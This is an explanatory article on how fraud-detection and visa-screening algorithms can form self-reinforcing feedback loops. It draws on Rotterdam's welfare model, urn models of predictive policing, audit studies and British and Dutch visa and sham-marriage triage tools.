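In 2017 the city tried a newer version of the scoring model on current recipients. It drew 151 people from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 101 at random from all recipients, and the investigators did not know which group each person was in. The city stopped benefits or reclaimed money in 40.4% of the high-scoring cases and 30.7% of the random ones. If the scores were worthless, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The evidence was stronger for stopped benefits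 alone, which occurred in 22.5% of the high-scoring cases and 8.9% of the random ones. The city reclaimed money about equally often in both groups.

The model's advantage over random selection fell from about 1.8 times in the laboratory to 1.3 times in practice. Selection in the training data is a likely cause, but it may not be the only one. The two tests used different versions of the model and different parts of the ranking, and because of a delivery error, the team chose the test groups using benefit data that were six months old.

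Later internal documents rated the model 50% more accurate than random selection, according to Lighthouse. If that refers to the hit rate, the model would have found violations in about 32% of cases instead of 21%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at a chart comparing the violators the model caught with the lawful recipients it wrongly flagged, and called the model "essentially random guessing". The blind test suggests that it did slightly better than random, at least at finding benefits that the city would stop.

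### Who scored high, and what the labels could have shown

Lighthouse first compared the scores of different groups of real people in the training data, such as parents and non-parents. It then scored copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, with everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. The second test isolates the effect of that characteristic on the score.

Language had one of the largest effects. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often when Lighthouse changed the data to give everyone poor Dutch as when it gave everyone good Dutch. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men when only sex changed. Parents' share of the high scorers was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but giving everyone one child made the flagged share only 1.09 times as large. Most of the gap for parents therefore came from other traits that go with parenthood, such as having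 been in a relationship.

These results show which groups the model scored higher, but not whether the higher scores were justified. Parents might commit more violations, or investigators might have searched in ways that found more violations among parents. The journalists needed the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels to distinguish these explanations, but the city withheld them. Without the labels, they could not check whether men and women with the same score had the same violation rate, or whether the model wrongly flagged one group more often.

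Even with the labels, Lighthouse could not have detected this kind of error without a record of how each person entered the data. In the example with the neighbours' tips, the model would look accurate when checked against all the labels, because 60% of the investigated women really were violators. Only the randomly selected cases could reveal the error, and Lighthouse did not know which cases those were.

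### The city's reply

Rotterdam called the findings "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable", according to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). The city told Lighthouse that its own tests had led to similar conclusions and that no such model could be entirely free of bias. It accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had raised the same concern about low literacy in *gekleurde technologie* (2021).

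The city adds in its public register that an employee always carried out the investigation, in the same way however the person had been selected. That would help keep the labels comparable, but it would not change who was in the data. According to the register's English translation, the algorithm also did not process age. Lighthouse's finding that age was the most important input is stronger evidence, because Lighthouse had the model itself. Rotterdam has not used the model since early 2022, and it stopped developing a replacement because it could not rule out bias linked to nationality or origin.

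## How retraining turns selection into a loop

Rotterdam retrained its welfare model every year, and the Dutch benefits agency retrained its childcare model every month. Both used data that came partly from people whom an earlier model had selected. Whether this repeated retraining makes a model worse depends largely on whether the model accounts for how many people the agency checked to obtain its findings.

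### The urn model

The standard mathematical treatment concerns police patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical precinct with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. It represents the crime records as an urn, a device probability theorists use to study self-reinforcing processes. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for those recorded in B.

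Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood that colour represents. The officer adds another ball of that colour only if they discover a crime there. The share of red balls is therefore both the record of past crime and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow.

In the model, an officer who visits a neighbourhood discovers crime at its true rate, which is a generous assumption about the police. But the precinct keeps only a count of crimes, so it has no record of the days when an officer visits A and finds nothing.

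If the true rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value x that follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to x^(r−1) × (1−x)^(b−1), where r and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it starts with 600 red and 400 black, the final share of red will lie between 57% and 63% in about 95 out of 100 runs. The true rate affects only how fast the urn fills, so the precinct never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike.

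Suppose the urn holds r red and b black balls, and the chance of discovering a crime on a visit is p in A and a different value, q, in B. The next new ball is then red with probability rp ÷ (rp + bq). The neighbourhood with the higher rate gains more balls per visit, and the extra balls bring it more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that its share of the balls tends to 100%, however small the difference in rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the second neighbourhood.

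The proof describes where the process ends, but getting there can take a very long time. Under the urn's rule, the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power p ÷ q. With rates of 10% and 11%, the number of black balls must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of black to red doubles. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, the officer would need more than a million visits to reach one third red and two thirds black. The process runs much faster if the police discard old records, because each new find then makes up a larger share of the records that remain.

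### Two groups and 1,000 checks

The same arithmetic applies to a fraud agency that allocates its checks by the number of fraud cases found. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 checks a year on two equally large groups of claimants, one with a true fraud rate of 5% and the other with 8%. In the first year, it happens to make 600 of those checks on the 5% group. After that, it splits each year's checks in proportion to the number of fraud cases it found in each group the year before. The average results are as follows.

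| Year | Checks, 5% group | Checks, 8% group | Finds, 5% group | Finds, 8% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 32 |
| 2 | 484 | 516 | 24 | 41 |
| 3 | 369 | 631 | 18 | 50 |
| 4 | 268 | 732 | 13 | 59 |
| 11 | 13 | 987 | 1 | 79 |

Each year the ratio of checks on the 5% group to checks on the 8% group falls by three eighths, so eventually every check goes to the 8% group, even though the 5% group accounts for 38% of frauds. The agency's hit rate rises from 6.2% to almost 8%, which managers would probably see as progress.

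Whether this outcome is a mistake depends on the agency's aim. If the rates never change and the agency wants only to record as many frauds as possible, checking only the 8% group is its best policy. Ensign and colleagues assume instead that each place should get police in proportion to its crime. By that standard, the 5% group should get 385 checks. In either case, the agency ends up with its policy without having decided on it.

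If both groups have a true fraud rate of 5%, the uneven split serves no purpose. The 600 checks yield 30 cases and the 400 yield 20, so the agency splits the next year's checks 600 to 400 again. The arbitrary first split persists, and 60% of recorded fraud is in one group. The number of cases found also varies by chance. Because this agency bases each split on only the last 50 or so cases, the split would drift from year to year until, usually after dozens of years, all the checks went to one group, even though both groups have the same fraud rate.

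### Reports from the public

Police also learn of crimes from residents who call them, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add such reports to the urn and assume that they follow the true rates. Let w be the weight that the records give to reports, and 1 − w the weight they give to crimes that officers discover. The share x of visits to A then settles where A's share of new records equals its share of visits:

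x = p[(1 − w)x + w] ÷ {p[(1 − w)x + w] + q[(1 − w)(1 − x) + w]}

Reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If two groups have fraud rates of 5% and 8%, and reports carry the same weight as fraud found by checks, the 5% group ends up with a third of the checks. Without reports it would get none, but a third is still less than its 38% share of the fraud. If reports carry only a tenth of the total weight, the group's share of checks falls to 14%.

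This result depends heavily on the assumption that reports follow the true rates. Tip-offs about benefit fraud come from neighbours and former partners, who may be more willing to report some kinds of people than others. In that case the reports would shift the split towards the informants' suspicions, and giving reports more weight could make the split worse.

### Discounting finds from heavily watched places

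Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. When the officer discovers a crime, the precinct draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. If officers spend 90% of their time in A, the precinct discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B, which exactly offsets the extra attention to A.

In the two-group example, the agency would keep 40% of the 30 finds from the 5% group and 60% of the 32 finds from the 8% group. That leaves 12 and about 19, which matches the true split of 38% to 62%. The agency could instead keep all the finds and divide each group's total by its share of the checks. This gives 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 and 32 ÷ 0.4 = 80, which is the same split. This second method is a form of inverse-probability weighting, which counts each checked case as one divided by its chance of being checked.

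The correction works only while the agency still checks both groups. By year 11 of the uncorrected example, 13 checks remain in the 5% group, and there is about an even chance that the agency finds no fraud in them. If it finds none, reweighting leaves the count at zero, so an agency that adopts the correction late may need to make new checks first.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations of Oakland, California, using data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents had 609, which was 87 times as many as the 7 in a randomly chosen neighbourhood. Estimates of drug use in the two neighbourhoods, which draw on public health surveys, differed by a factor of only 1.6, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day.

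The simulated urn started with 609 and 7 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. When the records included only crimes that officers discovered, the first neighbourhood's share of patrols moved towards 100%, although the survey estimates implied 61%. With the correction, the share came close to 61%. The team also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that models crime like earthquakes, with each incident raising the chance of further crimes nearby. The unmodified program's allocations varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right split. When the team discarded discovered crimes before passing them to the program, the allocations still fluctuated, but around the right split.

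Ensign and colleagues write that researchers have "empirically shown" the runaway loop, but the work they cite is also a simulation. It uses real Oakland records and survey estimates but simulates the patrols and the crimes they discover. The case for the urn model therefore rests on proof and simulation, not on measurements from a police force or fraud agency that let such a loop run.

### Counts and rates

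The urn model produces a runaway feedback loop because it doesn't record how many visits produced each count. In the first year of the two-group example, the agency found 30 frauds in 600 checks of one group and 32 in 400 checks of the other. A model that learns rates divides frauds by checks and gets 5% and 8%, which are both correct even though the groups were checked unequally. If both true rates were 5%, it would get 5% for both, and the agency would have no reason to keep the 600 to 400 split.

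Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, prove a general version of this for insurers. If an insurer chooses which claims to investigate using only its current model and the characteristics of the claims on file, it can update the model with the ordinary formulas, as if it had chosen the claims at random. The condition fails when investigators act on tips that the model never receives, as in the example of the neighbours who reported women.

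Most fraud models, including Rotterdam's, learn rates rather than counts, so the urn does not describe them directly. But the learned rates can reflect counts, without anyone noticing, if everyone the agency has not investigated is labelled "no fraud", as happened with one Dutch welfare model. Suppose each group in the example has 10,000 members and a true fraud rate of 5%. The training data then contain 30 frauds among 10,000 people in one group and 20 among 10,000 in the other. The model learns rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, which differ only because the groups received different numbers of checks. If the agency allots the next checks by these rates, the urn describes the process again.

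Even a model that learns the true fraud rates can miss later changes in them. If its estimates are 5% for one group and 8% for another, an agency that wants the highest hit rate will put all 1,000 checks on the 8% group. If fraud in the other group later rises to 12%, the agency's records won't show it. With 10,000 people in that group, the number of frauds would rise from 500 to 1,200 while the model's estimate stayed at 5% and the agency's hit rate at 8%.

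By contrast, if fraud in the 8% group fell to 3%, the next year's checks would reveal it and the agency would turn back to the 5% group. Checking only the top scores therefore corrects estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. A small sample can also produce a lasting underestimate by chance. If an agency checks 20 people from a group with a true rate of 10%, it has a 12% chance of finding no fraud. If it finds none, it may never check that group again.

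A simulation by Revelas and colleagues shows how a model that scores claims on several characteristics can keep the wrong weights even after many investigations. Each claim has two characteristics that run from 0 to 1, and both raise the chance of fraud equally, with a true weight of 1 each. The simulated insurer starts by guessing weights of 2 and 1. It always investigates the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, which is always a claim with both characteristics at their maximum. After 1,000 investigations, it knows how often such claims are fraudulent, but it has learned only the sum of the two weights. It has never investigated a claim that is high on one characteristic and low on the other, so its estimate of the first weight is still larger than its estimate of the second by one.

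With these settings, the estimates should end near 1.5 and 0.5. The insurer would then put the chance of fraud at 82% for a claim high only on the first characteristic and 62% for one high only on the second, although the true chance is 73% for both. Fraud is far more common in this simulation than in real insurance. As with Rotterdam's held-back cases, a test on investigated claims would not reveal the error.

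Revelas and colleagues then had the insurer choose claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. This method still favoured suspicious claims, but the investigated ones now varied, and over 50 runs the estimates settled around the true weights. They have not proved that this always works. Checking only the top scores can also do well, as it did in a simulation of tax audits discussed later.

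### Fraud models retrained on their own flags

A model that learns rates also needs correct labels, and repeated retraining can do more damage when a flag itself becomes the label. This happens when banks treat refused applications as confirmed fraud. Pombal and colleagues simulated several rounds of this with the real bank account applications described earlier.

Researchers trained a model on three months of applications, used a fourth month to set the threshold for a flag, and tested the model on a fifth. They did this four times, moving forward a month each time. Any application an earlier model had flagged counted as fraud in the later data, even if it was honest. In each round, they set the threshold so that the model would seem to flag 5% of honest applicants. By the last round, it was actually flagging 30% of honest applicants in the older age group, up from 8% in the first, but a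 bank in this position would still have believed the figure was 5%.

The low base rate helps explain the speed. Of 10,000 applications, about 100 are fraudulent. A model that flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones adds 495 false fraud labels to the data and at most 100 correct ones, so most of the fraud labels the next model learns from are false. The false labels also enter the data the bank uses to set the threshold. Flagging an honest applicant whom an earlier model flagged then no longer counts as a mistake, so the threshold can loosen without any apparent rise in errors.

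Pombal and colleagues tried two remedies. They set a separate threshold for each age group to equalise the false alarms, but the gap between the groups still tended to widen. They also discarded older data, which seemed to bring the believed error rate closer to the real one but increased the difference between the groups.

The effect of false labels on a group depends on whether they make it look more or less fraudulent. In a companion experiment with a single round of training, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, created two artificial groups with equal fraud rates and relabelled honest members of one as fraudulent until its rate appeared to double. The resulting models wrongly flagged that group more often. The team then gave one group twice the true fraud rate of the other and relabelled some of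 its frauds as honest until the two rates looked equal. These models tended to make errors at similar rates in both groups. An agency that overlooks fraud in one group may therefore be protecting that group's honest members from suspicion.

Benefits agencies investigate the people they flag, so their labels should be better than a bank's. The simulation fits these agencies best when the investigation is a formality or, as with Michigan's MiDAS, does not happen.

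Companies that retrain fraud models on their own cases sometimes report good results. For example, *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce system that retrains whenever the seven-day average of its main performance measure falls by 5%. Over 90 days, performance recovered as the system learned from new cases annotated by experts. This is evidence from a real system that retraining can help a model keep up with new kinds of fraud. But if experts annotate only the cases the system flags, performance on annotated cases can improve while the system misses as much fraud as before.

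Labels inherited from an older system can make a new model look better than it is, as a recent test of AI agents illustrates. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which simulates a company's data systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. It trained models largely on labels recommended in its instructions, which marked the couriers that an existing risk engine had already deactivated. On later cases labelled in the same way, its ranking scored 0.932, where 1 is perfect. That score measures agreement with the old engine's decisions, and the agent wrote in a note that the labels did not prove intent.

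### When people change their behaviour

In all these examples, people commit the same amount of fraud however the agency chooses whom to check, but real people may react to those choices. Machine learning researchers call predictions performative if they can "influence the outcome they aim to predict", a definition Pombal and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and others. Performative predictions change the crime or fraud itself, whereas the patrols in the urn model change only what the police record. When predictions are performative, even a perfect record of last year's fraud may predict next year's poorly.

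Pombal and colleagues simulated fraudsters who adapt to detection. They added two artificial clues to the bank data that made fraud easy to spot in one of two groups, then made the clues useless in the test data. Models trained with the clues relied on them and failed to learn some of the useful patterns in the real data. They detected less fraud after the change, and their errors were less evenly split between the two groups than those of models trained without the clues. The result shows how a model can fail, but because the researchers scripted the adaptation, it doesn't measure how quickly real fraudsters learn.

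The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made a broader objection in *Against Prediction* (2007). The police have a fixed number of officers, so when they watch one group more closely, they must watch everyone else less. The watched group may then commit less crime and everyone else more. Total crime depends on how strongly each group responds to the risk of being caught, which economists call its elasticity. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of the book, Shalizi explains that economists had judged profiling by the share of searches that succeed, when the purpose of a police department is to reduce crime.

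A worked example shows how far these two measures can diverge. Two groups of 10,000 people have fraud rates of 5% and 8% when each group gets 500 checks. The agency then moves 300 checks from the 5% group to the 8% group. In the first case below, every 100 checks moved prevent 20 frauds in the 8% group but lead to 50 more in the 5% group. In the second case, they prevent 50 frauds in the 8% group and lead to 20 more in the 5% group.

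| | Equal checks | 8% group responds less | 8% group responds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, 5% group and 8% group | 500 and 500 | 200 and 800 | 200 and 800 |
| Frauds, 5% group | 500 | 650 | 560 |
| Frauds, 8% group | 800 | 740 | 650 |
| All frauds | 1,300 | 1,390 | 1,210 |
| Hit rate | 6.5% | 7.2% | 6.3% |

Targeting raises both the hit rate and the amount of fraud when the 8% group responds less, and lowers both when that group responds more. An agency that judged its policy by the hit rate would therefore draw the wrong conclusion in either case.

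Harcourt's second argument does not at first assume that anyone's behaviour changes. If police concentrate on one group, its share of recorded offenders will exceed its share of actual offenders, and each year's statistics will seem to justify more concentration. Harcourt calls this the ratchet effect. By year 4 of the two-group example, the 8% group accounts for 81% of recorded frauds but 62% of actual ones. In *Minority Report*, Harcourt (2011) adds that people lose jobs and their families come under strain because of convictions, which can lead to more crime and so help make the prediction true.

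### The reply that targeting deters

*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a published response to Harcourt's book, argues that profiling is always efficient and that statistical methods have no theoretical flaw if properly implemented. It objects that the ratchet argument assumes no deterrence. If closer attention makes the watched group offend less, the police will find less crime there and have reason to shift effort elsewhere, which would slow or stop the ratchet.

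This is a fair objection to the ratchet, at least where police learn rates. If they allot patrols by counts, the objection holds only if deterrence outweighs the extra finds that extra patrols bring. The objection is weaker against the argument about responsiveness, which already assumes that people can be deterred. On that argument, police would need to know how strongly each group responds in order to implement profiling properly. Harcourt admits that "we have no idea", and offers only a guess that groups with high offending rates respond less, because the causes of their offending, such as a lack of legal work, would also make them harder to deter. *Against Prediction* concedes that data on police searches measure neither the groups' true offending nor their responsiveness. Without this information, defenders of profiling cannot show that it reduces crime in any particular case either.

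### What audits did to later claims

Tax records provide some evidence on how people respond to audits. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the wages of low-income Americans, mostly those with children. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, audits several hundred thousand claims a year by post. It holds back the refund and asks for proof, such as school records showing that a child lives with the claimant. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, studied what audited people did afterwards.

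The IRS chooses these audits partly by risk score, so simply comparing audited and unaudited people would be misleading. But some of the variation in who gets audited is close to random. Guyton and colleagues compared about 510,000 audited returns with 980,000 unaudited ones that had broken similar rules and received similar scores, all from 2008 to 2015. A year later, about 65% of the unaudited people claimed the credit. The share was about 30 percentage points lower among audited people, a reduction of nearly half. The gap narrowed to between 10 and 13 points after four years, mainly because unaudited people also stopped claiming, perhaps as their children grew up.

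Some of this fall is surely what the audits are meant to achieve. In an earlier version of the paper (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2018), most of the reduction appeared to be in claims that the IRS might have flagged for breaking the rules. Some audited people's children also reappeared on other taxpayers' returns, possibly those of relatives entitled to claim for them.

But the audits established little about who was eligible. More than half ended with the IRS refusing the credit because its letter was undeliverable or the taxpayer did not reply. People whose letters never arrived reduced their later claims about as much as those who replied but were still refused. Guyton and colleagues suggest that the withheld refund was enough to deter them, but cannot tell whether the people who claimed less were ineligible or were eligible and gave up.

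People who proved their claims provide better evidence of whether audits discourage eligible people from claiming the credit. The IRS allowed between 7% and 9% of claims in full, and a year later these claimants' use of the credit had fallen by 7 to 9 percentage points relative to unaudited people. In the full set of audits, which includes higher-risk returns, there was no clear fall, with changes of −2 points for the self-employed and +5 for wage earners. Guyton and colleagues call these estimates naive because people who succeed in an audit differ from others in ways the comparison does not account for. Audits therefore seem to drive away some eligible people, but the data do not show how many.

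The people whose returns were most likely to attract an audit were also the most likely to keep claiming the credit after one, a result that bears on Harcourt's guess. If the scores identify the riskiest claimants correctly, the people the IRS targets most respond least to audits. Harcourt's argument also depends on people outside the target group cheating more as their risk of an audit falls, which a study of audited people cannot measure.

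Withdrawal can also change what a later model learns. Suppose a heavily checked group has 1,000 claimants, 80 of them fraudulent. If a tenth of the honest claimants give up and all the fraudulent ones continue, the fraud rate rises from 8% to 8.8% with no increase in fraud. A model that learned this rate correctly would lead to more investigations of the group, and more of its honest members might then stop claiming.

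## Visa and marriage checks in which a refusal counts as evidence

A visa refusal can be weak evidence about the applicant, as can the refusal of a tax credit after an unanswered letter, and later events rarely strengthen it. Officers often refuse visitor visas because they doubt that the applicant would leave on time. The applicant stays at home, so nobody learns whether the officer was right. Courts have the same gap in their records for defendants they jail, as do banks for customers they turn away.

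A model trained with "refused" as the label for a risky visa applicant and "issued" as the label for a safe one learns to predict what officers decide, which depends partly on how closely they look. These labels are tempting because visa records look complete. A visa office has a decision on every application it has processed, whereas a benefits agency has no finding for a claim it never investigated.

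### How a nationality can stay high-risk

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries apply for visas every year, and 100 in each group would overstay if admitted. The visa office rates a nationality red if officers refused more than 20% of its applicants the year before, and green otherwise. Officers check green applications quickly and refuse 15% of them. They interview red applicants and call their employers. This way they catch more people who would overstay, but they also find more gaps in honest applications, and they refuse 30% of red applicants.

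Suppose an agent in country A sells forged bank statements one year, and A's refusal rate reaches 22%. The police then arrest the agent, and A's applicants are again no riskier than B's. The following year looks like this:

| | Country A, rated red | Country B, rated green |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would overstay if admitted | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 300 | 150 |
| Refused, but would have left on time | 240 | 110 |
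| Admitted | 700 | 850 |
| Admitted and overstayed | 40 | 60 |

Country A's refusal rate of 30% keeps it rated red every following year. The closer checks stop 20 more overstayers in country A than the quick checks do in country B, but they also turn away 130 more honest people. The office cannot weigh the overstayers stopped against the honest people refused, because it never learns which refused applicants would have gone home.

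Records of overstaying give the opposite impression of the two countries, with a rate of 5.7% among visitors from A and 7.1% among those from B. They don't settle the question either, because A's lower rate could mean that its applicants are safer or that the closer checks on them work.

In this example, a red rating sustains itself even if officers do not defer to it, because it leads to closer scrutiny, which produces more refusals.

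### The British streaming tool

UK Visas and Immigration, which decides visa applications for the Home Office, began rolling out a "streaming tool" in 2015. The tool used yes/no questions to rate each application green, amber or red, and an officer then made the decision. The fullest official description is in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Bolt, 2017). It defines red applications as those "appearing to have a greater likelihood of refusal" because of the applicant's circumstances. By that definition, the rating predicted the officer's decision rather than the applicant's behaviour.

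Managers told the inspectors that they fed the tool data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions after arrival. Breaches are better evidence than refusals because they record what admitted people did, although they also depend on whom enforcement officers look for. The Home Office also updated the tool with intelligence and with feedback from decision makers, through which officers' past judgements could influence later ratings. These inputs do not show that the Home Office counted refusals by nationality.

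Bolt's figures for visit visas at the Croydon centre cover January and February 2017. The last column gives the number of decisions managers expected an officer to make in a day.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Decisions expected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

Red applications made up 27% of the total and 74% of the refusals. An accurate tool would produce this pattern, but so could officers who had three times as long to find fault with a red application as with a green one. Officers did not follow the rating automatically, since they issued visas to nearly half of the red applicants. Among people applying to settle in Britain, officers approved 72% of red applications, despite their higher risk rating, and 62.5% of amber ones.

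Bolt's main concern about the tool was confirmation bias, that officers would give too little weight to evidence against the rating. The checks on decisions did nothing to counter this. Managers reviewed decisions that went against the rating, such as refusing a green applicant or approving a red one, but did not have to review those that agreed with it, except as part of general quality checks. Croydon had five managers to review more than 3,600 decisions that went against the rating in two months, while about 3,300 refusals of red applicants did not require this review. Officers therefore had a reason to agree with the tool, and a wrong refusal that matched the rating was less likely to be found.

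When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. A prediction of refusal had become an argument for refusal.

In June 2020 two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) and Foxglove, asked the High Court to find the tool unlawful (Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). They argued that it was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). JCWI's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) alleges that the tool built on practices "such as targeting particular nationalities for immigration raids". If raids concentrate on one nationality, more of its overstayers will enter the breach data, and a tool that uses those data could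 rate later applicants of that nationality as riskier.

The Home Office rejected the campaigners' description of the tool, BBC News reported. It still suspended the tool from 7 August 2020, before any court had ruled. It promised a redesign that would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality", according to the claimants' barristers in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020). This promise supports the claim that nationality played a part in the ratings. It is still only an allegation that past enforcement raised a nationality's rating, which then led to more refusals and an even higher rating.

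The Home Office replaced the tool with what it called an "interim workflow routing solution". It was still using that name when inspectors examined visit visas in December 2022 and January 2023, according to the immigration law site EIN.

### Sorting marriages for investigation

British registrars refer certain couples to the Home Office, which looks for sham marriages, meaning marriages intended to get around immigration law. In April 2019 the Home Office introduced a triage model developed with machine learning, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021). The model applies eight risk factors and rates each couple red or green, with green meaning no investigation. In a year spanning 2019 and 2020, the Home Office investigated 1,299 of the 16,600 proposed marriages that included a non-European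 partner, or about 8%, according to *The Home Office Laboratory*.

Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from freedom of information requests by Public Law Project, a legal charity, which describes them in *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision-making in the Home Office* (2021). The charity obtained a partly redacted equality impact assessment and appealed for the rest. According to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner*, the Home Office had by then disclosed three of the model's eight factors: the registrar's observations of unusual behaviour, the number of trips the couple had taken together and the age difference between them. The Home Office stated that nationality was not an input.

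The model's results still differed by nationality. It gave a red rating to between 20% and 25% of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner, compared with around 15% of those with a Pakistani partner and 10% of those with an Indian partner. These figures come from a poorly labelled graph in the impact assessment. openDemocracy reports a different pattern for investigations, in which couples with an Albanian partner were almost twice as likely to be investigated as those with a Bangladeshi partner, the group with the next highest rate.

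The Home Office built the model from "historic outcomes and associated data on sham marriages", according to the impact assessment. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence for the charity, explained how those outcomes could skew the model. Investigators who distrust couples of a certain nationality, or couples with a ten-year age gap, may question them more rigorously and so judge more of their marriages to be shams.

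Suppose 10% of the investigated couples in each of two groups are shams, and investigators recognise all of them. They also wrongly reject 10% of the genuine couples in the group they distrust, but only 2% in the other. They will then record 19% of the couples in the distrusted group as shams, and about 12% in the other. A model trained on these records can learn this false difference without data on anyone's nationality if age gaps or travel histories differ between the groups.

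A visa refusal could affect a later marriage check through the couple's travel history. A person who cannot get a visa has fewer chances to travel with a British partner. If the model counts a lack of shared trips against a couple, an earlier refusal would make their marriage look more suspicious. This is an inference, because the Home Office has not disclosed how the model weighs each factor.

The Home Office introduced the model partly to reduce the opportunity for explicit discrimination under its previous rules. The Public Law Project pointed out that officials had reached the historic outcomes under those same rules. The documents therefore show that past investigations shaped the model, but not that findings from couples the model later selected went back into it, which would complete the loop.

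The tribunal accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination" but dismissed the appeal in 2023. It held that publishing the other factors would help people evade the checks and would do little to explain the discrimination, because the registrars' referrals could also be a source of it. The charity then began a separate legal challenge to the model itself, according to Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*.

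### The Dutch visa profiles

The Dutch foreign ministry's system recommends a fast, regular or intensive track for each short-stay visa application, according to the ministry's *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (2023). The recommendation depends on records about the applicant, sponsor or employer, such as an earlier overstay, and on group profiles. Each profile combines at least three of seven characteristics: purpose of travel, nationality, age group, sex, place of application, marital status and occupation. One profile covered Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling*.

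Fixed rules can form a feedback loop, just as a retrained model can, when officials apply them repeatedly to new decisions. The ministry stresses that the algorithm is not self-learning, because officials wrote its "if-then" rules. Those rules create profiles from all earlier applications and from data from partners such as the immigration service. The ministry keeps the data for up to five years and each profile for at most a month, so it has to keep renewing the profiles as the data change.

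In *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen*, a second opinion that the ministry commissioned, Terstegge and Hutter (2022) describe half of such a loop. They expected officers to refuse a larger share of applications in risk profiles because of the closer examination, and to approve more of those in favourable profiles because nobody would examine them closely.

Refusals may also feed back into the risk profiles, but this is less certain. A set of characteristics becomes a risk indicator only after at least 200 cases in which it led to "certain behaviour", a phrase that leaves open whether a refusal counts. The minister's answers to parliament suggest that refusals matter. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024), the minister compared how often Yemenis appeared in risk profiles with how often officers refused them. The published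 design makes a feedback loop likely, but these documents do not measure one.

The minister denied that the system led to ever higher refusal rates. The refusal rate on the intensive track had fallen from almost 56% in 2017 to about 33%. But a loop can persist without the rate rising further, as it does for country A, whose refusal rate reaches 30% and stays there. The rate can also fall because more people are put on the track. If officers refused 560 of 1,000 people in one year and 990 of 3,000 in a later year, the rate would drop from 56% to 33% while the number of refusals rose by more than three quarters.

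The ministry also ran the kind of experiment that the Dutch childcare benefit study lacked. It gave 42 officers six invented applications, varied the track marked on them and found no effect on the officers' decisions. Even if every officer judged all six, each track would have appeared on only about 84 decisions, too few to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. The experiment also left out the extra examination on the real intensive track, where an officer may interview the applicant again and may refuse the application because of what the applicant says.

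Two outside teams looked for bias. The government's own Rijks ICT Gilde did the first study, which the ministry rejected partly because it examined the link between profiles and officers' decisions instead of the algorithm alone. The Canadian company SigmaRed did the second, which covered about 2.5 million applications and found no disproportionate discrimination by age, sex, marital status or nationality, except possibly against Yemenis. SigmaRed compared the recommended tracks with the historical data behind them, which can show whether the algorithm distorts the records but not whether past officers treated a nationality unfairly.

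The Dutch foreign ministry's data protection officer advised it in 2021 to stop profiling visa applicants, and in May 2023 the Dutch privacy regulator summoned the foreign minister to explain the system, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023). The ministry had once told the lower house of parliament that the system was high-risk AI, but by March 2025 it had listed the system in the lesser category of "impactful algorithms" in the Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision*. The system was still in use in February 2026, under a slightly different name, according to the Algorithm Register's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs*.

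### Scarce staff, human decisions and real differences

Both governments defend sorting as a way to use limited staff well, and they have a strong case on this point. Britain processed about 2.9 million visa applications in 2015-16, and Bolt agreed that dividing them into groups was sensible. But a shortage of officers justifies only sorting itself, and does not show that nationality or past refusals are good evidence to sort by.

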